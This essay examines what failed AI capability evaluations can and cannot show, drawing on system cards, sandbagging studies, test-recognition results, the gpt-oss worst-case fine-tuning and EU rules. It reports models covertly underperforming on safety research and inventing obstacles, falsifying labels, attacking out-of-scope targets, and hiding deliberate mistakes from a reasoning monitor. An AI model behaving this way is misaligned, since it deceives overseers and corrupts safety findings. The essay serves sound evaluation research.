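A developer who cannot show that a capability is absent can act as if it were present. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards, a stricter set of protections against misuse and theft, because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would help someone make biological or similar weapons. It had not established that the model needed these safeguards. It judged the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 to be below the threshold for them. Two months later, OpenAI applied its safeguards for High biological capability to ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, though it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

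These decisions required developers to show that a capability was absent, so a failed or inconclusive test no longer counted in favour of releasing a model with lighter safeguards.

OpenAI did the same with GPT-6 Astra, Sol's successor. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced in August that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or attack well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. OpenAI paused work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. From August 7, it also required monitoring whenever staff ran Astra with tools. It estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. By the time OpenAI released the model on September 3, it had concluded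 that Astra did reach the Critical level.

In that case, the precaution proved justified less than four weeks later. A developer can always say that it cannot rule out a capability, so the statement tells readers little unless the developer also says which result would have ruled the capability out.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, comes closer to this for biology. OpenAI gives an indicative threshold for each test, usually based on how well human experts do. It also reports what the score would be if every refusal were counted as correct.

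| Test | Questions | Threshold | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting laboratory protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |

The adjustment reverses the result of the last test. Astra exceeded the threshold on three of OpenAI's four tests in this group, and OpenAI decided, as a precaution, to treat it as High. OpenAI calls the adjusted score a conservative upper bound on performance, but the adjustment corrects only for refusals. Better tools or prompts could still correct some of the wrong answers on the protocol test.

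OpenAI was less cautious about the next level up. Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests for Critical biological capability, which involve tasks such as predicting how a mutation changes a protein, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. Yet OpenAI introduces these tests as only a lower bound on capability, because fine-tuning, longer runs or different software might bring out more. To reach OpenAI's conclusion from the low scores, a reader would need to know how much the scores could rise with stronger elicitation.

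Such conclusions can also go out of date quickly. OpenAI found in September that Astra did not reach the High level for AI self-improvement. By November it was releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, which did reach that level, as the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

### Zeros in a system card

The number of attempts a test allows can greatly change its result, and developers now often report this effect. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on an AI research test and later recalculated it as about 0.72 by allowing several attempts. In the Astra card, OpenAI reports that attackers who hid malicious instructions in material the model read had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts, down from 27.0% for Sol.

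The card also reports several zeros. In one test, OpenAI checked whether Astra would try to get around a second AI model's decision to block an action. Astra never did, while Sol tried in 5% of runs. In another, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking tasks and placed an easier, out-of-bounds target nearby. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none.

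Other results in the same document show how narrow these findings are. When the obstacle was an ordinary warning, such as an "access denied" message, Astra looked for a way around it in 19% of runs. The AI Security Institute also gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs, for instance by trying to get malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in two of 500 runs.

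An evaluator who had run only OpenAI's hacking test would have reported that Astra never strayed from its assigned target. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

OpenAI also reports a positive control for sandbagging, which, as Kaur observed, laboratories rarely do. It told Astra to do badly on purpose and hide this, then tested whether a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning could detect it. On a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, the monitor caught fewer than 11% of the answers that Astra got wrong on purpose. On a software benchmark it caught none, so the lack of an alarm there is no evidence against sandbagging of this kind. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging.

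### Models that recognise tests

Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had three days to test Astra before its release. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would do, it falsified labels in none of 20,000 runs. By the usual formula, the 95% upper limit on the rate of falsification in that version of the task is 0.015%. Apollo nevertheless said that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. The testing period was short, and at the highest reasoning setting Astra remarked in 50.6% of runs that it might be in a test.

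A simple model shows why this matters. Let p be the rate at which a model misbehaves when it does not recognise a test, and q the share of test runs in which it does. If the model always behaves well in a test that it recognises, the evaluator observes a rate of only

p × (1 − q).

If q is one half, only 10,000 of the 20,000 runs are informative, and the upper limit on p doubles to 0.03%, which would hardly matter. But evaluators can count only the runs in which a model writes down its suspicion. If the model silently recognised 99.9% of the tests, only 20 runs would be informative, and the upper limit would be about 14%.

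OpenAI tried to make its test harder for models to recognise by replaying 54,218 real tasks that its employees had given to coding agents. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, but it also said it might be in a test in 9.6% of these runs, against 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had said this, Astra received about 57% fewer flags, so openly stated suspicion does not explain its better result. This check cannot detect suspicion that a model does not state.

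Bad behaviour can also be less informative when a model recognises that it is being tested. In the AI Security Institute's hacking simulations, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake and sometimes identified real flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only targets it correctly believes are simulated, those attacks are weaker evidence of what it would do in a real network. The Institute is still investigating this.

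METR raised a related concern after testing Sol. It found Sol's open cheating and other visible misconduct somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it and so would probably notice worse misconduct. METR wrote that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Astra did misbehave much less in OpenAI's tests, which could be due to better alignment or better concealment. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that tests of a model's behaviour alone are increasingly vulnerable to this ambiguity. The problem is probably growing, since GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had.

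### Poor work that earlier tests did not reveal

The Astra card also reports that the AI Security Institute found no instances of Astra sabotaging AI safety research unprompted. The Institute cautioned that it had tested only a narrow range of behaviour. In November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that Astra does worse on safety research than on comparable work, often without telling the user. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, dates the first signs to August 20, when OpenAI's researchers noticed Astra abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that did not exist.

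To measure the problem, OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content, changing only the names, comments and documentation so that one version looked like safety research and the other like capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. Sol did essentially equally well on both. OpenAI then removed some of the runs to see what explained the gap.

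| Runs that OpenAI included | Gap between the two versions |
|---|---|
| All | 6 percentage points |
| Without explicit refusals | 5 |
| Also without runs where Astra's reasoning stated a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also without runs where its reasoning expressed any ethical doubt | 0.75 |

Searching Astra's reasoning for a decision to hold back would have missed most of the effect. In employees' everyday use, that kind of search found such decisions in 0.25% of requests for safety work and 0.11% of requests for capability work. OpenAI says the 0.25% figure might be a lower bound on how often Astra underperforms. The paired tasks revealed more because they compared how much work Astra did, regardless of whether its reasoning mentioned holding back.

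People disagree about how sinister Astra's underperformance is. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was strategically hiding its abilities, and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation, though it cannot rule out motives that never appear in the model's reasoning. Several reactions that Mowshowitz collects in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* also support a less sinister explanation. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" suggests the model is uncomfortable with tasks such as training other models to break safety rules. But the researcher Neel Nanda replies that an aligned model would just say it didn't want to help.

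The consequences for anyone reading a safety report are the same whichever account is correct. Researchers increasingly use AI agents to attack and audit other models. If an agent quietly does less than it could, the researchers may conclude that an attack does not work or that a model is safe, when the agent never made a serious attempt.

### Complaints about what reports leave out

The most common complaint about company reports in 2025 was that they gave scores without explaining why those scores implied safety. For instance, OpenAI's o3 model matched or beat human experts on most of its reported biology tests, yet OpenAI placed it below the High threshold and did not say what result would have put it above. The thresholds in the Astra card are an improvement, but two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune (2026) that the card had "barely any details" about OpenAI's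 internal test of factual errors, not even the number of test items. Without that number, a reader cannot calculate the sampling error.

Academic papers have similar faults, but often lead readers to the opposite mistake of underestimating AI. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identifies 18,574 papers that tested language models and estimates that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the particular models tested. Of the full papers on models that can reason before answering, only 21.2% disclose whether the researchers had turned reasoning on. A paper may therefore report that "AI" fails at diagnosis when the researchers tested a cheap model without reasoning or tools.

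Gringras and Salahshoor also measured how far the tested models lagged behind the best ones available at the time. The median gap was 10.45 points on a capability index, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But most papers don't give the date of testing, so they often had to estimate it. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model included in the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Gringras and Salahshoor don't claim that the papers' conclusions are wrong, since nobody has repeated the tests with better models.

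Outside evaluators could check more of what developers claim if developers let them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, find that these evaluators often get limited access and information, and little time. In September 2026, leading developers promised to work with independent evaluators. OpenAI signed agreements with four such evaluators in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but considers them well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

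Giving evaluators more access will not settle what a negative result means. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that results are informative much beyond the settings tested. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims for evaluators to verify or disprove. This would at least clarify which claim a search that finds nothing is meant to support.

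### What a reader needs to know

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, advise policymakers to ask what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. To answer those questions for a negative result, a reader needs the following information:

- The claim itself, including the threshold and the result that would have led the author to the opposite conclusion.
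- The exact version of the model, the date of the test, and whether reasoning, refusals and output filters were on.
- The number of tasks, the number of attempts at each, and an upper limit on the success rate that allows for related attempts.
- How the testers chose the tasks or passages. A random sample will mostly miss rare but serious cases, as it did with VaultGemma.
- The tools, prompts and fine-tuning they tried, and how long they spent improving them.
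- How often the same procedure succeeded on a positive control, and how closely that control resembled the real target.
- How many tasks were hard enough to find the limit of the model's ability.
- How the testers scored refusals, crashes and cheating, and what the result would be if they had scored them differently.
- How often the model showed signs of recognising the test, and whether the result changes without those runs.
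- Who ran the search, including any AI agents that did part of the work, and whether the developer could change or block the report.

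## Arguments that infer absence from a failed search

A reader who has all this information must still judge whether it supports the developer's conclusion. Developers can set out their reasoning in a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If the evidence is a failed search, the safety case usually contains an inability argument: evaluators tried hard to make the model do something dangerous and failed, real users will do no better, so the risk is low.

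### What the argument assumes

An inability argument needs four premises:

1. People who cannot get the model to do the test tasks cannot use it to cause the harm.
2. The model did not hold back during the tests.
3. Nobody with access to the model will get more out of it than the evaluators did.
4. The model, the tools people use with it and the group of people who have access will not change in ways that matter.

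Evaluators can't stage a real attack, so they test tasks that are only substitutes for the harm. They often test the easier parts of a harmful activity, reasoning that a model that fails at the parts will fail at the whole. This reasoning is fairly convincing for a model acting alone, but a person using the model may be able to do the part it can't. A trained virologist who wants help with planning does not need a model that can correct laboratory mistakes. Evaluators may also have overlooked a threat. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model also trained on genomic data might notice biological threats that people have missed.

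It is hard to tell from a model's answers whether it held back. In the AI Security Institute's auditing game, one model hid only its hacking ability, and the auditors became less suspicious of it after they trained it on other tasks. The premise about users has also failed in practice, when Google's Project Zero got far higher hacking scores than Meta had reported. The last premise becomes less likely to be true every month, as people publish new tools and prompting methods.

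A developer who is 90% sure of each of the argument's four premises, and whose doubts about them are independent, can be only 66% sure that all four are true. The risk may still be low if a premise is false, so the argument justifies at least 66% confidence that the risk is low.

### When evaluators can stand in for an attacker

In Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Clymer describes elicitation as a substitution. Evaluators replace the people or the model they do not trust with a stand-in meant to be at least as dangerous, then measure what the stand-in can achieve. If it is at least as dangerous, its best result is an upper bound on what the original would achieve.

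For human attackers, this means comparing the testers' labour and skill with the attackers'. Clymer gives the example of 100 full-time contractors who try to misuse a model. They probably outnumber the lone terrorists who might try the same thing, and each is probably more skilled. The comparison would not cover a government. Barnett and Thiergart note that evaluators may be unable to match a state's specialists, and cannot easily find out how skilled those specialists are because that information is secret.

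Finding a stand-in for a model that may be holding back is harder. Evaluators often use a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to comply with every request. Clymer expects this training to remove any reluctance that appears across many kinds of task, such as a general aversion to causing harm. It may not remove sandbagging confined to a few important tasks. Evaluators can address that by fine-tuning the model on the dangerous task itself, provided that the training covers the cases where the model underperforms and penalises it for underperforming.

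Choosing the training tasks at random does not guarantee that they include those cases. Clymer imagines ten dangerous tasks, five for training and five for testing. Suppose the model sandbags on only one task, which is to cooperate secretly with another AI system. The test score misses this ability wherever the task is placed. If it is in the test set, the model isn't trained on it and fails the test. If it is in the training set, the test does not measure it.

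Using very similar tasks for training and testing would solve this problem, but the model might learn the skill during training. The evaluators would then overestimate what it could do before training, which is the safer mistake if they only want to know how dangerous it could become. Training on human demonstrations can also fail because the model may detect that it did not write them, imitate them well, and still underperform when it writes its own answers. One remedy is to insert human passages into the model's own text at irregular intervals, so that it can't predict which parts it will have to imitate.

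Training penalises underperformance only if the evaluators can recognise or demonstrate better work. In the experiments with weak teachers, for example, a sandbagging model learned to write wrong answers that convinced a weak judge. Clymer adds that good human work can be a poor example for a model. On the RE-Bench research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did, so an agent that copied the experts might do worse.

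Even when both conditions hold, training may not remove the underperformance. The evaluators may have too few demonstrations, or the model may avoid good strategies, so reinforcement learning never rewards them. Clymer worries more about such ordinary failures than about models that deliberately interfere with their own training, and calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question".

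Developers could instead argue that sandbagging is unlikely. Clymer thought that models at the time were probably incapable of sandbagging selectively, but that argument no longer works for the strongest models, because GPT-6 Astra hid most of its deliberate mistakes from a monitor when OpenAI told it to. A developer therefore can't say that Astra is unable to sandbag, though this result isn't evidence that it does so unprompted.

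### Why the argument is weaker for released weights

Clymer's analysis assumes that the model and its surroundings stay fixed. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can come close to meeting this assumption by repeating the tests whenever better methods appear. If the results get worse, it can add safeguards or withdraw the model.

After publishing a model's weights, a developer can repeat the tests but can't withdraw the model. Its evaluators would have to stand in for everyone who might improve the model while copies exist, and Clymer doubts that any team can represent the whole machine-learning research community. Suppose the evaluators missed a dangerous ability, and each year there is a 10% chance that somebody publishes a way to bring it out. The chance that this happens within five years is 41%.

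Evaluators who can fine-tune a model or use a version without safety training have an advantage over ordinary users, but Barnett and Thiergart note that this advantage disappears if attackers steal the weights. An inability argument that relies on this advantage therefore also needs evidence that the developer can keep the weights secure.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released the weights of two models called gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) say they wanted to imitate an attacker who has technical expertise, can collect specialised data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but can't build a comparable model from scratch.

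The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward gpt-oss for answering unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without damaging its general ability. For biology, they trained it to answer specialised questions with the help of a web browser. In early tests, it was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they had OpenAI's o3 insert errors into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss to find them. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges with a command line and a browser, and blocked websites that contained solutions.

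They compared the result with o3, which OpenAI had judged below its High level in both fields, and with the open models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

| Comparison | Fine-tuned for biology | Fine-tuned for hacking |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss before fine-tuning | Much better on many tests | Slightly better on professional challenges, but within the margin of error |
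| o3 | One point ahead on one of OpenAI's four tests and behind on the rest; about level on four outside tests | Never ahead |
| Other open models | Generally ahead, by 3 to 5 points over DeepSeek R1 on the outside tests | Not compared |
| Human experts | Ahead on long answers about biological threats, behind on finding protocol errors | No measured baseline |

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. Testing a fine-tuned model was a much stronger check than seeing whether the released version refused dangerous requests, which is how developers had often assessed open models. The result is good evidence that an attacker with similar methods and money could not, in mid-2025, have quickly made gpt-oss much more capable than o3.

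The conclusion about biology depends heavily on OpenAI's classification of o3, which critics had found poorly explained. If OpenAI misjudged o3, a finding that gpt-oss is no more capable than o3 is not reassuring.

In hacking tasks, the fine-tuned model often failed because it wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools or abandoned promising approaches too soon. Wallace and colleagues think more hacking practice would not help much, because the model had already been trained extensively as an agent. Better software might help, since they gave the model only basic tools and acknowledge that other researchers have improved results with software that tracks progress and divides work among several agents. In the most realistic test, which used five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints, so the scores don't show how close any model was to succeeding.

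The researchers also considered attackers who retry. They fitted a curve to their results and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. They think this many attempts might be practical for a well-funded group privately searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

Attackers could also train the model on material that OpenAI had left out. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology from the training data and halved the amount of some other biology data. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. The researchers suggest that attackers may gain little by putting biology data back. But they did not try further training on the filtered documents, and they list it among the ways their estimate could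 be too low.

OpenAI also argued that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk, because on most biology tests another open model already scored at or near its level. Wallace and colleagues had not fine-tuned the other open models for harm, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss would add. But they warn that comparisons with existing models can justify a long series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, and recommend that developers also consider the absolute level of risk. They expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued, so their reassurance about gpt-oss does not apply to its successors.

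### Whether a failed test can set an upper bound

Barnett and Thiergart argue that better evaluations of the present kind will not solve the underlying problem. They cite Project Zero's retest, in which new software raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflows from 5% to 71%, even with a single attempt. Nobody could have predicted that gain from the original score. They conclude that failing to elicit a capability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks it.

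They also criticise a common way of extending the argument to future models. Many developers test for weaker "precursor" abilities and assume that a model is safe to develop further until these appear. But a model might gain the precursor and then the dangerous ability between two tests, or gain both together because they depend on the same underlying improvement. A better elicitation method could also bring out both at once.

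Barnett and Thiergart are less pessimistic about misuse by people. They think evaluators can in principle assess this risk if they are better than attackers at finding dangerous uses, but that current evaluations fall short. They see no comparable solution for a misaligned model acting on its own, partly because fine-tuning can't reliably bring out a skill that no human can demonstrate, such as exploiting an undiscovered kind of security flaw.

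One reply is that developers need only a probability and a safety margin to make a reasonable decision, not a guaranteed upper bound. Clymer accepts that elicitation may leave some underperformance, as long as the margin covers it. Suppose the danger threshold is a score of 60% and a model scores 35%. If stronger methods had raised scores by more than 25 points in only one of 50 comparable cases, the developer could estimate about a 2% chance that the model is really above the threshold.

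No developer has published a record like this, and the known retests are not a random sample. Project Zero's gain of 66 points on the first attempt would also have exceeded almost any margin. A developer could instead measure the detection power of its elicitation method on control models with hidden abilities. If it starts with a 10% probability that a model has a dangerous ability and wants a failed search to lower that below 1%, the method needs a detection power of at least 91%. To show this with 95% confidence, the developer would have to unlock 32 independent control models without a failure, but the final round of the auditing game had only two sandbagging models.

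As Barnett and Thiergart argue, testing gives no guarantee, but the reply correctly notes that a decision doesn't require one. If the concern is misuse by people with limited resources, evaluators could plausibly build enough controls, and compare their own skills with the attackers', to estimate how likely a test is to find an ability the model has. But if a model may be hiding abilities beyond those of its evaluators, no known control is similar enough to support that estimate.

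### The European test for an anonymous model

European data-protection law doesn't require certainty either. It does not apply to anonymous information, so a developer has a strong reason to claim that a model trained on personal data is anonymous. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets two conditions for anonymity. The likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not. A model built to supply personal data, for example by imitating a particular person's voice, can't count as anonymous.

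Both likelihoods must be insignificant for every person in the data, so a low average is not enough. This matters for people with unusual records, whom several privacy defences failed to protect. The EDPB's definition of extraction includes probabilistic extraction, which suggests that developers should not test with greedy decoding alone. The EDPB does not say what probability counts as insignificant. Authorities decide case by case, and the documents they should look for include reports of who tested the model, when, how and to what extent.

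The Opinion told authorities to use guidance on anonymisation from 2014, which the EDPB has since moved to replace. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft adopted for public consultation in July, keeps the standard of an insignificant likelihood and confirms that the likelihood need not be zero. Under the draft, data counts as anonymous if nobody can isolate a person's record, link it to other data or infer information about the person. Data that fails any of these three tests needs further analysis. PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data* reports that membership inference alone can be enough to fail the inference test. A model could therefore fail even if no attack extracts any of its training text.

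Under the draft, whether data is anonymous also depends on who holds it. The same information can be anonymous for a research institute that cannot identify patients but personal for the hospital that supplied it. The EDPB warns developers not to rely on an attacker's supposed lack of motivation, and says that a contract forbidding identification can only supplement technical protection. It also recommends rechecking periodically, because identification usually gets easier. If the likelihood of identification is no longer insignificant, the data becomes personal again.

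In November 2025, the European Commission proposed making this dependence on the holder part of the legal definition of personal data. Mondaq's *EDPB Guidelines On Anonymisation* reported in July 2026 that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had apparently dropped the change from its version, and that the final outcome was uncertain.

### The elicitation duties in the EU code

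For dangerous capabilities, European rules focus on how developers test. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is voluntary, but developers who sign it must meet its testing requirements before they release a model that could pose large-scale risks. They must match misusers' ability to elicit capabilities from the model, and they must use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk that it deceives them during the test. These two requirements cover both of Clymer's substitutions. Developers must also test the model with tools like those its users will have.

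Under the code, a low score is not enough for developers to judge a risk acceptable. They must also include a safety margin that accounts for possible under-elicitation, the accuracy of similar past assessments and improvements after the test. In their report to the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees these models, they must justify the decision and name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. They must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the Office asks. The code suggests allowing at least 20 working days for most evaluations, whereas Apollo Research had three days to test Astra.

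Developers still choose most of the standards by which the Office will judge them. The code requires measurable levels of risk but lets developers define them. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that developers also decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, without having to disclose these choices as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public classification that would make the choices visible without dictating them. Outsiders can already make limited comparisons. For example, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers had reported about their methods with the code's elicitation duty.

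The code explains one way to comply with the EU's AI Act, but following it does not conclusively prove compliance. The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. An amending law in July 2026 mainly postponed the rules for high-risk uses and left the core requirements unchanged, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. The AI Office has been able to enforce the duties since August 2, 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on August 24 according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or August 29 according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of the requests concerned safety, security and independent evaluations. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can evaluate a model itself.

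### Narrowing a privacy claim

Neither standard covers how a developer should word a negative finding. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a language model on notes on 50,000 patients and lets its staff use it through a chat page. An auditor looks for the notes in the model's output and finds none. The hospital wants to announce that the model does not reveal patient records.

The auditor chose 3,000 patients at random and calculated, for every 50-token opening in their notes, the probability that the model would continue with the next 50 tokens word for word. No passage from these patients' notes had a probability above one in a million. By the rule of three, up to 0.1% of all the patients, or 50 people, could still have such a passage. Because the law protects every patient, the auditor repeated the calculation for all 50,000. The highest probability for anyone was two in a billion, so the hospital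 could state a rate that covered every patient.

At that rate, a leak is still possible if someone tries often enough. A billion attempts on the most exposed passage would produce it about twice, on average. Someone who makes a million attempts, spread over any of the passages, has at most a 0.2% chance of succeeding even once. The hospital's claim therefore needs to specify a maximum number of attempts, which the hospital can enforce by limiting requests from each account.

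The calculation covers an adversary who has the opening of a note and uses ordinary sampling at the settings the auditor tested. It does not cover someone who asks about a patient using different wording, or a model that reveals a diagnosis without copying the note. It also assumes that users see only the model's replies. Someone with the weights could alter the model or use a more efficient extraction method. The calculated probabilities stay the same as long as the weights and settings do, but people will find new ways to prompt the model, so the claim needs an expiry date.

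The auditor also ran a membership-inference attack, which flagged 2% of the patients in the training data and 0.1% of other patients. The hospital should not call the model anonymous on this evidence. It can say:

> For every patient, we tested whether this version of the model would continue their notes word for word. With the current settings, a user who has the openings of the notes and sees only the model's replies has at most a 0.2% chance of obtaining a 50-token passage within a million attempts. We have not ruled out other disclosures, and a membership attack had some success. We will test again by December 2027, or earlier if we change the model or its settings, lose control of the weights or learn of a relevant new attack.

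If the hospital needs a claim that covers every prompt and attacker, it will have to retrain the model with differential privacy and rely on the proof.

### Narrowing a capability claim

Suppose a company plans to sell access to a small model and wants to say that the model cannot take over a business's computer network. Four security specialists spent six weeks trying to make it do so. They used a version that did not refuse requests, gave it hacking tools and fine-tuned it on practice networks. Then they ran it once on each of 120 new simulated networks, spending up to $200 per run, and it never succeeded.

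If the runs are independent, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is 2.5%. At that rate, an attacker who tried four networks would have just under a 10% chance of taking over at least one, but an attacker who tried 100 would have a 92% chance, so the company can't claim that persistent attackers will fail. To show with the same 95% confidence that the chance over 100 attempts is below 10%, the specialists would need to test about 2,850 networks without a success.

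These limits apply only to attackers who get no more out of the model than the specialists did. The company might reasonably assume this of one or two people working for a month with public software, but not of a government. The specialists could fine-tune the model and remove its refusals, which customers can't do, so the company has some margin with customers. Thieves who took the weights would have the same access as the specialists and could make as many attempts as they could afford.

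The specialists may also have missed an ability that the model hides. To check their method, they tried it on 20 control models with hidden hacking abilities and unlocked 18. The 95% lower limit on the method's power is about 72%. If the company started with a 30% probability that its model could reliably take over such networks, the failed search lowers that to about 11%. Using the observed rate of 90% instead would give 4%, but the company takes the more cautious figure. It can say:

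> In 120 simulated business networks, our specialists never got this version of the model to take over a network. If one or two people with public software get no more out of the model than our specialists did, they have less than a 10% chance of success in four $200 attempts, by our 95% limit. We estimate an 11% chance that the model has a reliable ability that our specialists missed. These figures apply only to access through our servers. They expire in June 2027, or earlier if someone steals the weights or new software raises the model's score on our routine hacking tests by more than ten points.

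The 11% also depends on the starting probability and on how closely the control models resemble the real one. If the company considers 11% too high, it could test its elicitation method on more varied control models, or monitor customers' use closely enough to stop an attack if the model can carry one out after all. Running the same procedure on more networks will not help.
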